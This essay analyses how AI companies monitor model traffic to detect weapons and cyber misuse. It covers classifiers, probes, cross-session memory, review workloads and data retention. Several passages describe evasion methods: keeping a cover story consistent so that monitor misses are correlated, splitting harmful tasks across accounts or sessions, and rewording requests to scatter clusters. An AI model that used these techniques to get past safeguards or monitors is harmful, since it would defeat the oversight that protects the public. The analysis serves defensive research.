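Detection can replace prevention only if someone can act on it before the harm occurs. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* gives an extreme example: if a person could destroy the universe by snapping their fingers, no amount of surveillance would help. In ordinary cases, the relevant delay runs from the harmful session until someone acts on it, including the days a flagged account waits for human review.

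The monitor's misses also have to be independent, meaning that evading it once does not make evading it again more likely. If they aren't, a hundred queries may give the monitor only one chance of detection.

A ban only delays a user who can open another account or move to a rival's equally capable model with weaker monitoring. Redwood Research relied on identity checks and the threat of prosecution as much as on bans.

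Finally, detection must come before the user has enough information to do the harm. The group in Yemen that built guidance software with Claude kept its offline simulation toolkit after Anthropic banned its accounts. A ban cuts off future help, so it is most useful early in a project and has no effect once the user has all the help he needs.

### A toy model

This toy example uses invented numbers, only to show how much the conditions matter. Suppose a project needs *n* harmful sessions with the model, and the monitor catches each one with probability *p*. If the misses are independent, the project goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 30 sessions, that is 21% at a 5% catch rate and 74% at a 1% catch rate.

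Now suppose the company acts ten sessions after the monitor raises a flag. Because the project ends at session 30, only flags raised in the first 20 sessions leave enough time to act. At a 5% catch rate, the chance of getting through rises from 21% to 36%.

| Sessions in which a catch comes in time | 1% catch rate | 5% catch rate | 20% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (immediate action) | 74% | 21% | 0.1% |
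| 20 (action ten sessions late) | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 1 (project needs a single session) | 99% | 95% | 80% |

*Chance that the whole project gets through.*

A good monitor can be effective in a long project even with some delay, but no monitor in the table is adequate for a project that takes one session. The bottom row also overstates the value of detection, because detection there succeeds only if it stops the answer, and offline monitoring would find the misuse after the user had read the answer.

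The length of the project matters as much as the quality of the monitor. The 5% detection rate that catches 99.4% of projects with 100 queries catches only 79% of those with 30. Anthropic expects a weapons project to take "dozens of queries", which is closer to 30 than to Redwood Research's hundreds. To let through no more than one 30-query project in twenty, a monitor would need to catch 9.5% of sessions if the company acted at once, and 14% if it acted ten sessions late. These rates are still modest, but a one-session project would require 95%, so the monitor would have to be about as reliable as a block.

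### Disguised work

All of these figures assume that the monitor's misses are independent, but a competent attacker will try to make them dependent. Someone who presents a weapons project as vaccine research will use the same cover story in every session. If the story gets past the monitor once, it will probably do so again. One reason Anthropic gave for its broad block on biology in Fable 5 is that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

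Suppose half of all projects are disguised so well that the monitor never detects them, and the monitor catches the other half in 10% of sessions. The average catch rate is still 5%, but the share of projects that get through rises from 21% to 52%. Even if each project took 300 sessions, half would still succeed, because the monitor would never catch the disguised ones. A company that measured only its average catch rate would see no difference between the two cases.

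Redwood Research suggested building the monitors on different base models, varying their training data, and randomly leaving out parts of what each one reads, so that a single trick would be less likely to fool them all. The biology service could also reject questions that did not seem to be about biology, in case a user drew out dangerous information in a form the monitors could not interpret. Redwood Research acknowledged that the plan would fail against anyone who could consistently get past both the model and the monitors.

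It also proposed a test in which several red teams, each with experts in biology and in language models, would try to get answers to about 50 varied bioterrorism queries. The company would have to show that the teams were very likely to be caught before they finished. The teams could practise beforehand on a copy of the system built from openly available models. This test measures how often a whole project escapes detection, whereas a standard test measures single queries. It can also show whether the monitor's misses are related. If a monitor catches 5% of single queries and its misses are independent, it should catch 92% of the red teams within 50 queries. A much lower figure would mean that the teams had found a way to evade the monitor repeatedly.

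Misses can be dependent even when users disguise nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on one route into its models, so they caught nothing in any session on that route.

### Biological weapons

Of the severe risks, biological weapons made by amateurs best fit the argument that detection can replace prevention. That argument depends on amateurs needing help over a long period. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic was not confident that they always would, since someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone. It provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis and accepted that its protection was lower where a little guidance would be enough. Redwood Research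 doubted that 1 to 30 very good answers would help a bioterrorist much, but acknowledged that the disagreement over its plan might depend on this question.

Anthropic's version of the argument relies more on finding jailbreaks than on finding users. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, which would leave at most 6 to 12 days with a working jailbreak over a 60-day project. The interruptions would seriously hinder an amateur who needs advice whenever an experiment fails, but would be less of a problem for someone who can save up questions. Even that person might need hours to get an answer. When Anthropic tested an earlier classifier, people who had already obtained seven of the eight answers still needed at least three hours of work to get the last.

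As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become publicly available since it launched new classifiers in May 2025. This is encouraging, but the company could not tell whether its vendors had found none in private forums because none existed or because they lacked access to the right forums. It had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it had not found it actionable enough to prioritise. Its protection against biological weapons therefore depends mostly on blocking answers and fixing the block when it fails, and much less on detecting misuse by an individual user over many sessions.

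The argument is weaker when users are more capable. In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, a more powerful model, could significantly help well-resourced threat actors if it had no safeguards. A professional team needs fewer answers than a novice does, can spread its questions over more accounts, and knows what a legitimate research project looks like.

### Cyberattacks

Redwood Research made a different argument about cybercrime. Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that is not vastly better than they are adds to the harm mainly by making their work cheaper. The damage grows with the volume of misuse, and an AI company can tolerate some misuse. Redwood Research suggested that keeping the number of criminal queries below 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query.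 A company could run cheap monitors on all traffic and expensive ones on a sample, estimate the total damage, and introduce identity checks if the estimate grew too large.

This argument still seems right for fraud and routine break-ins, where the company can learn from early cases before many more occur. But it depended on models not being far better than human hackers, and OpenAI has since concluded that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. When a model can carry out a whole attack, a single session may be enough to do the damage, so the average cost per query is no longer a very useful measure.

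OpenAI's framework tracks a harm only if it is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel its effects at once or cannot feasibly remedy them. For such risks, a usage monitoring claim is credible only if the monitors can catch the preparation. They have time to do so if an attacker spends three weeks mapping a hospital's network, but may have only an hour if the attacker asks an autonomous model to find a way in and encrypt everything.

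### Single dangerous facts

Some facts are dangerous because they remove the one obstacle a project could not get past. Anthropic does not design its ASL-3 measures to withhold commonly available single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin, reasoning that they are not the hard part of making a weapon. This reasoning is sensible for anything a search engine would return, but it does not cover rare facts, such as why a particular production step keeps failing.

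In the toy model, a user needs only one session to get an answer like that, and only a block or an AI model that lacks the knowledge will keep it from them. Detection can still help somewhat if the rest of the project takes months, because police can visit a person who has already read the answer, provided the company knows who they are and reports them in time. The safeguard is then the referral to police, which depends on an identity check made before the session.

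### How monitoring affects the red-teaming standard

In a footnote to the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic made the threshold for passing red-teaming depend partly on its monitoring and how quickly it fixes jailbreaks. Monitoring and quick fixes can replace some prevention because the standard concerns whether attackers can "consistently" extract dangerous help, and a jailbreak that the company fixes within days does not give consistent access.

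Suppose a skilled person needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the average for the four people who answered all eight questions in Anthropic's public test of an earlier classifier. If nobody repairs the jailbreak, the attacker can use it for an entire 60-day project. If Anthropic finds and repairs each jailbreak within ten days, the attacker needs six of them, or 300 hours of work, assuming each is as hard to find as the last. Faster repair therefore makes the same classifier a better defence, and a company that repairs jailbreaks quickly could accept a lower red-teaming score.

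Replacing prevention with detection becomes absurd if taken too far. If a safeguard took one hour to break but was restored every morning, an attacker would spend 60 hours breaking it over the same project, slightly more than they would spend on a strong safeguard that nobody ever repaired. Few people would release a bioweapons-capable model on that basis. The standard did not encourage them to, because Anthropic still required intensive red-teaming of any generally available system.

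Before release, red-teamers can measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, but developers can only forecast how long it will take to repair, including the time needed to notice a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret. In May 2025 Anthropic thought it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but in February 2026 it reported that repairing the jailbreaks it had found privately was taking longer than it had hoped. By the reasoning in Anthropic's footnote, slower repair requires a higher pass mark.

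### When anyone can download the model

Detection cannot replace prevention for a model whose weights anyone can download, such as the many that DeepSeek and Alibaba have published. As with stolen weights, the developer cannot monitor or ban the people who run the model, and it cannot repair or withdraw their copies. In the toy model, the catch rate is zero however long the project takes.

Prevention also becomes harder once a model's weights are public. Anthropic warns in the same footnote that red-teaming may then be difficult or impossible to pass, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily. Unmoderated fine-tuning of a hosted model by untrusted users has the same effect. Redwood Research also noted that these users could train the model on knowledge its monitors don't have.

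Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is one safeguard that stays with a published model. Anthropic removed some such data from Claude Opus 4.6, but thought that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning. A developer therefore has most of its control when deciding whether to publish. In the LessWrong discussion of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the original version of Redwood Research's essay, a reader objected that monitoring hosted models would achieve little if an open model could do the same harm. The author agreed that the open release itself had to be prevented. The reader also asked what would stop wealthy groups from training their own models as the cost fell. That is a harder problem, and monitoring customers cannot solve it.

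A sufficiently dangerous open model would also weaken the case for strict safeguards on hosted models, since an attacker would use the open one instead. OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

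### Estimating the risk in numbers

A developer that wants to trade detection against prevention needs a common measure of the two. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses the attacker's time as that measure. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could give real help to novices, so the developer cannot argue that the model is harmless and has to show instead that, with its safeguards, the expected harm stays below a threshold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinction between safety cases that rest on a model's inability to help and those that rest on safeguards.

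The developer first asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get answers to them, and the developer records how many requests each member fulfils over time, grading each answer by how helpful it is compared with one from the unprotected model. Banning the testers would leave them too little time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. The developer can then measure in hours how much both the classifier and the bans delay misuse.

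The next step converts delay into risk. The experts estimate *a*, the number of attempts per year, and *D*, the expected damage from a successful one. They also estimate how long attackers are willing to keep trying, as a distribution *f*(*t*), and the chance *p*(*t*) that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. The annual risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where the integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded model and again with no model at all, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards enter through *p*(*t*). If an attacker could make all his requests to an unprotected model in 30 days, and evading the safeguards takes another 45, then he reaches on day 75 the chance of success he would otherwise have had on day 30. Many attackers will have given up by then.

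Suppose, using invented figures, that there are ten attempts a year and each success would kill 10,000 people. If the average chance of success is 0.1% without the model, the expected deaths are 100 a year. With an unprotected model, the chance is 2% and the expected deaths are 2,000. With the safeguards, the chance is 0.2% and the expected deaths are 200. The safeguards have removed most of the danger, but the model still adds 100 expected deaths a year, which the developer has to compare with its threshold.

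The evaluation continues after release, for example through a bug bounty. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To find out whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to finish. The developer's month starts only when it learns of the problem, so in this example it would have about two months to notice the jailbreak.

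The model rests on six assumptions. It assumes that attempts take at least two weeks, occur at a steady rate and are independent of one another. It also assumes that the AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Finally, it assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and gain nothing from making more than a fixed number per day. Clymer and colleagues call some of these assumptions false, but they believe a developer can make all of them cautious.

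Several of these assumptions are doubtful in the cases that matter most. A widely shared jailbreak helps many attackers at once, so their attempts are no longer independent. It may also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, which the simulation rules out. The model measures penalties in hours, which cannot represent fear of arrest, so it probably undervalues detection in that respect. Clymer and colleagues consider the case difficult to make where a few requests could cause serious harm, and they left open the problem of threats that develop faster than a developer can respond.

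The inputs are also weak, because nobody has good data on how many people attempt a biological weapon each year or how long they persist, and the result is directly proportional to the number of attempts. For similar reasons, Anthropic declined in May 2025 to give a numerical target for its own safeguards. It did not think anyone could make confident quantitative statements about this risk, and instead aimed to put significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. OpenAI suggests using past jailbreak counts as evidence, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* questions this because such counts reveal little about one sophisticated team that jailbreaks a new model repeatedly, and for some weapons even one such team would be unacceptable.

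Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still generally better than having none. They are probably right if a developer uses it to compare safeguards. The unknown number of terrorists multiplies the risk equally whether the developer spends money on faster repair or on a stronger classifier, so it affects that choice much less than it affects the absolute risk estimate. The absolute estimate is far less trustworthy, and a developer that released an AI model because the estimate fell just below the threshold would be relying on the part of the calculation it knows least about.

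## Monitoring traffic in real time and afterwards

How often a monitor catches misuse depends first on how well its developer has defined misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains a guard from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the content the guard should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. A guard trained without an allowed list refuses too many legitimate questions on the same subject.

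### From policy to classifier

To make training examples, the researchers used a language model without refusal training to write questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased these examples, wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless questions and answers from contractors, so that the guards could learn what ordinary traffic looks like without training on customers' conversations. When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

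Anthropic used the examples to train two guards, both language models adapted for classification. The input guard checks the prompt. The output guard scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), each time predicting whether the whole answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but they may see the start of a harmful one. In one test, a small installation error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the guard had flagged an answer.

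Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the system, and in more than 3,000 hours nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. They also tested a later version, tuned for everyday use, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an additional 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human test is therefore weak evidence of how well the later version would have withstood skilled attackers. In a later public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

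### A cheap screen and a stronger classifier

Most traffic is harmless, so a developer can save money by screening everything cheaply and sending only the suspicious part to a stronger model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which works this way. The original system's output guard checked answers without the prompts, so it could miss disguised answers that look harmless on their own. The new guards check prompts and answers together.

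The cheapest screen they tried is a linear probe, which uses the numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each of these numbers, called activations, by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. On one openly available model, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system takes a running average of the score, so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the final score combines the two:

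*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of the test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
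| Separate input and output guards (older design) | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One guard reading question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small model as screen, stronger model for about 10% of traffic | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe as screen, stronger model for about 5.5% of traffic | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The clearest gain is that the new system uses less compute. Anthropic contrasts its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of early 2025, but in this comparison the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the alternatives refused less than the final system. The evidence for greater robustness is also weak, because the last figure in the table rests on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If the probe system were as easy to break as the design above it, testers would have found one or none in that many attempts about half the time. Testers did work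 for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

*Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that surveys these systems, cites Anthropic's estimate that the successor adds roughly 1% to computing costs. Google DeepMind has also deployed probes on its Gemini models to catch misuse for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model compares the answer with a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose, so screening by topic should miss less misuse, but it also sends more harmless traffic to the reasoning model, which uses more compute. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that run on Astra's activations and can pause an answer while another check determines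 whether it is harmful.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These rates come from questions chosen for a test, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% of all traffic.

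### Offline monitoring and human review

An offline monitor can use a larger model and more context than a real-time guard, and it can run for hours. It can also search old traffic for a newly discovered jailbreak. Some methods are practical only offline. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) considers grouping all past conversations by similarity. The computation grows with the square of the number of conversations (ten times as many take a hundred times as much), so a company might do this overnight but not before every reply.

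Human review comes last because reviewers' time is the scarcest resource. At OpenAI, an account that passes a set risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. Risk signals include repeated attempts to get prohibited help and requests that escalate towards something harmful.

### Ten harmful conversations in 100 million

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its first screen, which uses little compute, has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The screen flags 9 of the harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so a human reviewer would read about 11,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If a stronger classifier with the same rates then checks everything the screen flagged, about 8 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones remain.

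This is the base-rate problem: when harm is very rare, even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real cases. If a share *π* of all conversations is harmful, and a system has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, then its precision is

*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The screen alone has a precision of about 0.009%, and the two together about 7.5%. Overall accuracy is uninformative here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99999% of these conversations correctly. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), a theoretical paper on monitors that judge a whole history of requests, therefore treats the two kinds of error separately. Missed cases limit how safe the system can be, and false alarms determine how much useful help ordinary users lose.

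The figure of 100 assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If they made exactly the same mistakes, all 100,000 harmless conversations would remain. Both may well flag a virologist's question about a dangerous pathogen, for example. If the stronger classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless conversations it received, 10,000 would remain. Shared mistakes affect recall much less, because if each classifier catches 9 of the 10 harmful conversations, the pair must catch 8 or 9.

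Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence on how much such mistakes overlap. On jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores were less closely related to a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were to each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so false alarms may still be concentrated among scientists.

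The example also assumes that the company knows how many conversations are harmful, which it never does, and that each harmful one is recognisable on its own.

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and one person completes 40 a day. Reviewing everything the initial screen flags would take 2,500 people. After the stronger classifier filters those flags, three people would be enough if its mistakes are unrelated to the screen's, but about 250 would be needed if 10,000 harmless conversations remain. Reviewers would need to know enough biology or computer security to tell research from preparation for an attack, and it is hard to hire hundreds of people with that knowledge.

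Real guards leave reviewers many more cases than the example does. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, 100 million queries would produce 50,000 refusals, enough work for 1,250 reviewers. A guard can refuse this many queries automatically, but the company has to choose which cases people read.

One way to select flags for review is to count them by account and examine accounts with at least three. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a user who has 30 unrelated conversations has about a four-in-a-million chance of collecting three false flags. The rule clears nearly all ordinary users with little effort, but it does not clear a virologist whose conversations are all similar and so tend to trigger the same false flag. It also misses an attacker who uses each account only once or twice.

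### What to block and what only to log

Logging a harmless conversation takes away some of the user's privacy but doesn't interrupt their work as blocking it would, so a developer can log at a much lower level of suspicion than it blocks. In the example, blocking everything the lightweight screen flags would refuse 100,000 harmless conversations a day to stop 9 harmful ones. Logging those conversations instead would let the offline monitors analyze them.

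The choice between blocking a request and logging it for later review also depends on how much harm a delay could do. When a single response could reveal a dangerous fact, blocking is justified even if the guard is often wrong. Logging is more suitable when the harm builds up slowly or a request is ambiguous by itself, as with a batch of political posts. Attackers can also learn from a block that their last attempt failed, which helps them improve the next one.

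Developers can also vary the response by user. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests and gives its monitors more context, which lets most users keep a more helpful model. But an attacker on a new account starts with the ordinary settings.

### Keeping and reading conversations

Anthropic's 2023 policy requires logs for ASL-3 models to be kept for at least 30 days, which can be too short. If a weapons project lasts 60 days and the first alert comes at the end, an investigator can read only the second half of the conversations. The early ones may be the most revealing, since people often state their purpose before they learn to hide it.

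The longer a company stores conversations, the greater the risk that someone steals them, a court demands them, or the company uses them in ways its customers never agreed to. A sensible compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer. This works only if the company flags the early conversations before deleting them, so shorter retention requires better detection at the start.

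Staff access involves the same tension. A company can show reviewers only flagged conversations, hide names until they matter, record every viewing and require a colleague's approval before anyone reads a whole account. OpenAI runs an automated review first, which also means people read fewer conversations. But a reviewer who can open only the flagged conversation will miss a pattern spread across others, so some investigators must be able to read more widely. A small group with broad, recorded access is probably safer than a large group with slightly narrower access.

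### Zero data retention

Customers have good reasons to want zero data retention, since text that nobody keeps cannot later leak or be handed over to a government. Hospitals, law firms and banks have duties of confidentiality, so outside copies of their records can be a legal problem. Other companies want to protect source code or unreleased products. Privacy advocates worry more broadly about monitoring, because people discuss illness, religion and politics with AI models, and a system built to find weapon makers could later be used for other purposes.

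This arrangement still allows real-time guards. The provider has to process the text to answer it, and a probe or classifier can run at the same time and block the answer. Afterwards, the provider cannot monitor the text offline or have a person review it. If the contract permits, it might still keep a minimal record, such as that a certain account triggered the biology guard four times this week. The provider would then know which customer to contact, but not whether an attacker or a vaccine laboratory had triggered the guard.

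OpenAI's monitor looks for misaligned actions by Astra rather than for hostile users, but it faces the same constraint. It can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem, and OpenAI says it preserves the company's zero data retention commitments. As a result, a detailed explanation of why the system stopped a conversation is not always available. A misuse investigator would have the same difficulty if they received an alert but had no conversation to read.

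A provider could partly make up for this by accepting only vetted customers or by requiring customers to monitor their own users. The privacy case is strong for a hospital that already keeps records and answers to regulators. It is weaker for a reseller that lets anonymous people send requests through its account, because nobody may be able to investigate misuse.

### Models sold through other companies' clouds

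Many customers use a model through a large cloud company rather than directly from its developer. The cloud company may hold the logs and know who the customer is, while the developer knows how to recognise misuse. The two companies have to agree in advance who runs the monitoring systems, who receives the alerts, and whether the developer's investigators can read the conversation that triggered an alert.

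A guard's design affects how easily a developer can move it to a partner's systems. A probe has to run alongside the model because it uses the model's activations. With a separate classifier, somebody has to install, connect and update it in every environment. That connection can be missing even inside the developer's own systems, as with the contractor traffic that ran without Anthropic's biological classifiers.

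Coverage can also vary among one company's own products. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitor to Astra in an older API, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In a newer API, some requests have no persistent conversation ID, so the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests or automatically pause the conversation. A reviewer should therefore ask which interfaces are monitored and what the monitor can do in each, since "monitored" may mean that the system can block an answer or only that it can send an alert.

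Thousands of people may use a model through one business customer's app. OpenAI lets business customers attach a safety identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. The identifier is optional, and it helps only if the customer provides it honestly.

Stolen credentials make identity even less reliable. In one case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Misuse on an account like that is mixed with the victim's legitimate traffic.

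### Harmful work in harmless pieces

All the monitors described so far work best when a conversation is obviously harmful, but users can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. The operator of an Iranian operation that Anthropic calls GTG-30006 did this with web-development requests to build tools for spying on people inside Iran. The operator used free Claude accounts, spread over 16 organisations with one user each.

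Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were openly malicious. The safeguards were less consistent once the operator split the work across smaller, later sessions. The results included fake login pages that sent passwords to the operator and web pages meant to deliver malicious content only to visitors in Iran. The operator also used Claude to build a Windows program that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and extracted passwords from the browser. Anthropic found that the operator used Claude to build and test these tools, not to run live operations. It banned the accounts and added what it learned to its safeguards.

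The 90% refusal rate in this case measures how Claude handled an operator who stated the purpose openly. It gives almost no information about how Claude handled the divided requests, which are much harder to judge. Thousands of honest developers ask for help with a login page, and a safeguard that refused them all would be useless. The evidence of harm was in the combination of a login page that imitated a security company, a program that hid from antivirus software, and a delivery system aimed at one country.

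Similarly, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two other Iranian units in the same report, but the safeguards let through many of their requests to build the surveillance software itself.

### Monitoring across sessions

A monitor that examines each conversation separately cannot detect a pattern that exists only across several. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that detection therefore needs "state", a memory of earlier requests. Its example is someone getting a remote job under a false identity. Requests for help with a cover letter or interview practice are ordinary, but a provider that compares many of them may notice the same scheme behind them. The paper also points out a flaw in many tests of misuse split across requests. If a weak model could do the whole task alone, splitting it among calls to a stronger model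 does not demonstrate uplift.

Brown and colleagues built an attack that divides a task between models, and a defence against it. In the attack, a weaker, openly available model held the full plan and passed narrow pieces to separate sessions of GPT-5.2 without disclosing the purpose. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises by itself, but 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. A standard monitor caught almost every attack split up within a single conversation, but only about a fifth of those spread over separate ones.

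Their defence scores each request in the usual way, converts it into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and groups it with similar requests from any account. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group contains several moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic skips this last step and is barely delayed.

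They tested the defence on simulated traffic, counting an attack as caught if the system refused any part of it:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With memory across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With memory across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

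Memory clearly helps, and it also let the system catch attacks up to 31% earlier. But these are easy conditions compared with the earlier example, which had ten million harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and a 1.5% false positive rate would mean refusing 1.5 million of every 100 million conversations. For now, such a system looks better suited to choosing what investigators read than to blocking users automatically.

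Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found that rewording could scatter one attack across several groups, so Brown and colleagues made the system check neighbouring groups as well. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variations of the same trick across accounts. An attacker who disguises every piece can still complete part of a task.

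When an attacker divides a harmful task into pieces, a monitor may be able to intervene before the last one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that an AI agent working through a divided task typically does smaller harmful things, such as obtaining someone's login details, several requests before it finishes. The benchmark includes a harder test in which the attacker mixes the pieces with unrelated harmless requests. The paper also describes attackers who send the pieces to different tools and outside agents, so that no single tool or agent receives the whole task.

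Linking requests across accounts requires keeping some record of what people asked. A company could delete the text and keep only embeddings, but these still preserve much of the meaning, and a customer with zero data retention might reasonably object. The Brown system also needs the text of suspicious requests for its final comparison. Traffic on a partner's cloud may be stored separately, and no developer can group its own requests with those the same attacker sent to a rival.

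## Investigating hostile users

When a monitor flags an account, an investigator has to find out who is using it, what they are trying to do, and which other accounts belong to the same operation. The flagged conversation is seldom enough to establish all of this, so the investigator can also check where the logins come from, what else the user has asked for, and whether the model's output later appears on social media.

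### The teams and their reports

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have teams that investigate hostile users and publish some of their findings. A company's other business partly determines what its team can find.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team is part of the company's Safeguards organisation and can observe only how people use Claude. It gives each group it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The team's September 2026 report is 154 pages long, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The report includes indicators of compromise for several hacking groups. These are traces, such as internet addresses or file names, that defenders can search for on their own systems.

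OpenAI's reports usually describe an operation's actor first, then its behaviour, then its impact. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group has more kinds of evidence. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), one of a series, combines findings from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, the Google business that helps organisations respond to break-ins. The series also covers other companies' AI tools, so a case in it may not involve misuse of Gemini.

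Microsoft was tracking hacking groups long before chatbots existed, and it can observe attacks on users of its software. In July 2026 it described a technique it named CaptiveCrunch, in which hackers infect hotel guests' devices through the guest WiFi. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group using the same technique, and could describe how the group used Claude to build its malware and rebuild it whenever security software detected it.

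### Finding a lead

A request that a classifier has blocked can still be a useful lead for investigators. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic's investigators looked further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute, and they found a platform for accessing Claude covertly.

Other leads come from patterns of use, such as an account operating faster than any person could, or from deliberate searches. Anthropic found its conventional weapons cases through internal investigations, by looking for suspected weapons development instead of waiting for an alert.

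An investigation sometimes starts with a warning from another company. A China-based studio used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, and over two weeks in April 2026 more than 4,700 of them talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio used other providers' models to edit pictures and to suggest replies for its paid human workers. Anthropic passed the details to those providers and told Apple and Google how the apps got through app store review. An image model's developer would have had little chance of finding the scheme on its own, because an edited portrait isn't suspicious in itself. Even the Claude conversations looked like ordinary role-play when read one at a time.

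### Linking accounts

Investigators link accounts by what they share, such as login addresses, sign-up patterns, and reused text or code. In one of the biological cases, someone created an account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using the account, and logged in through proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used. A shared proxy is weak evidence by itself because many unrelated people may use the same one, but it is more persuasive alongside other signs.

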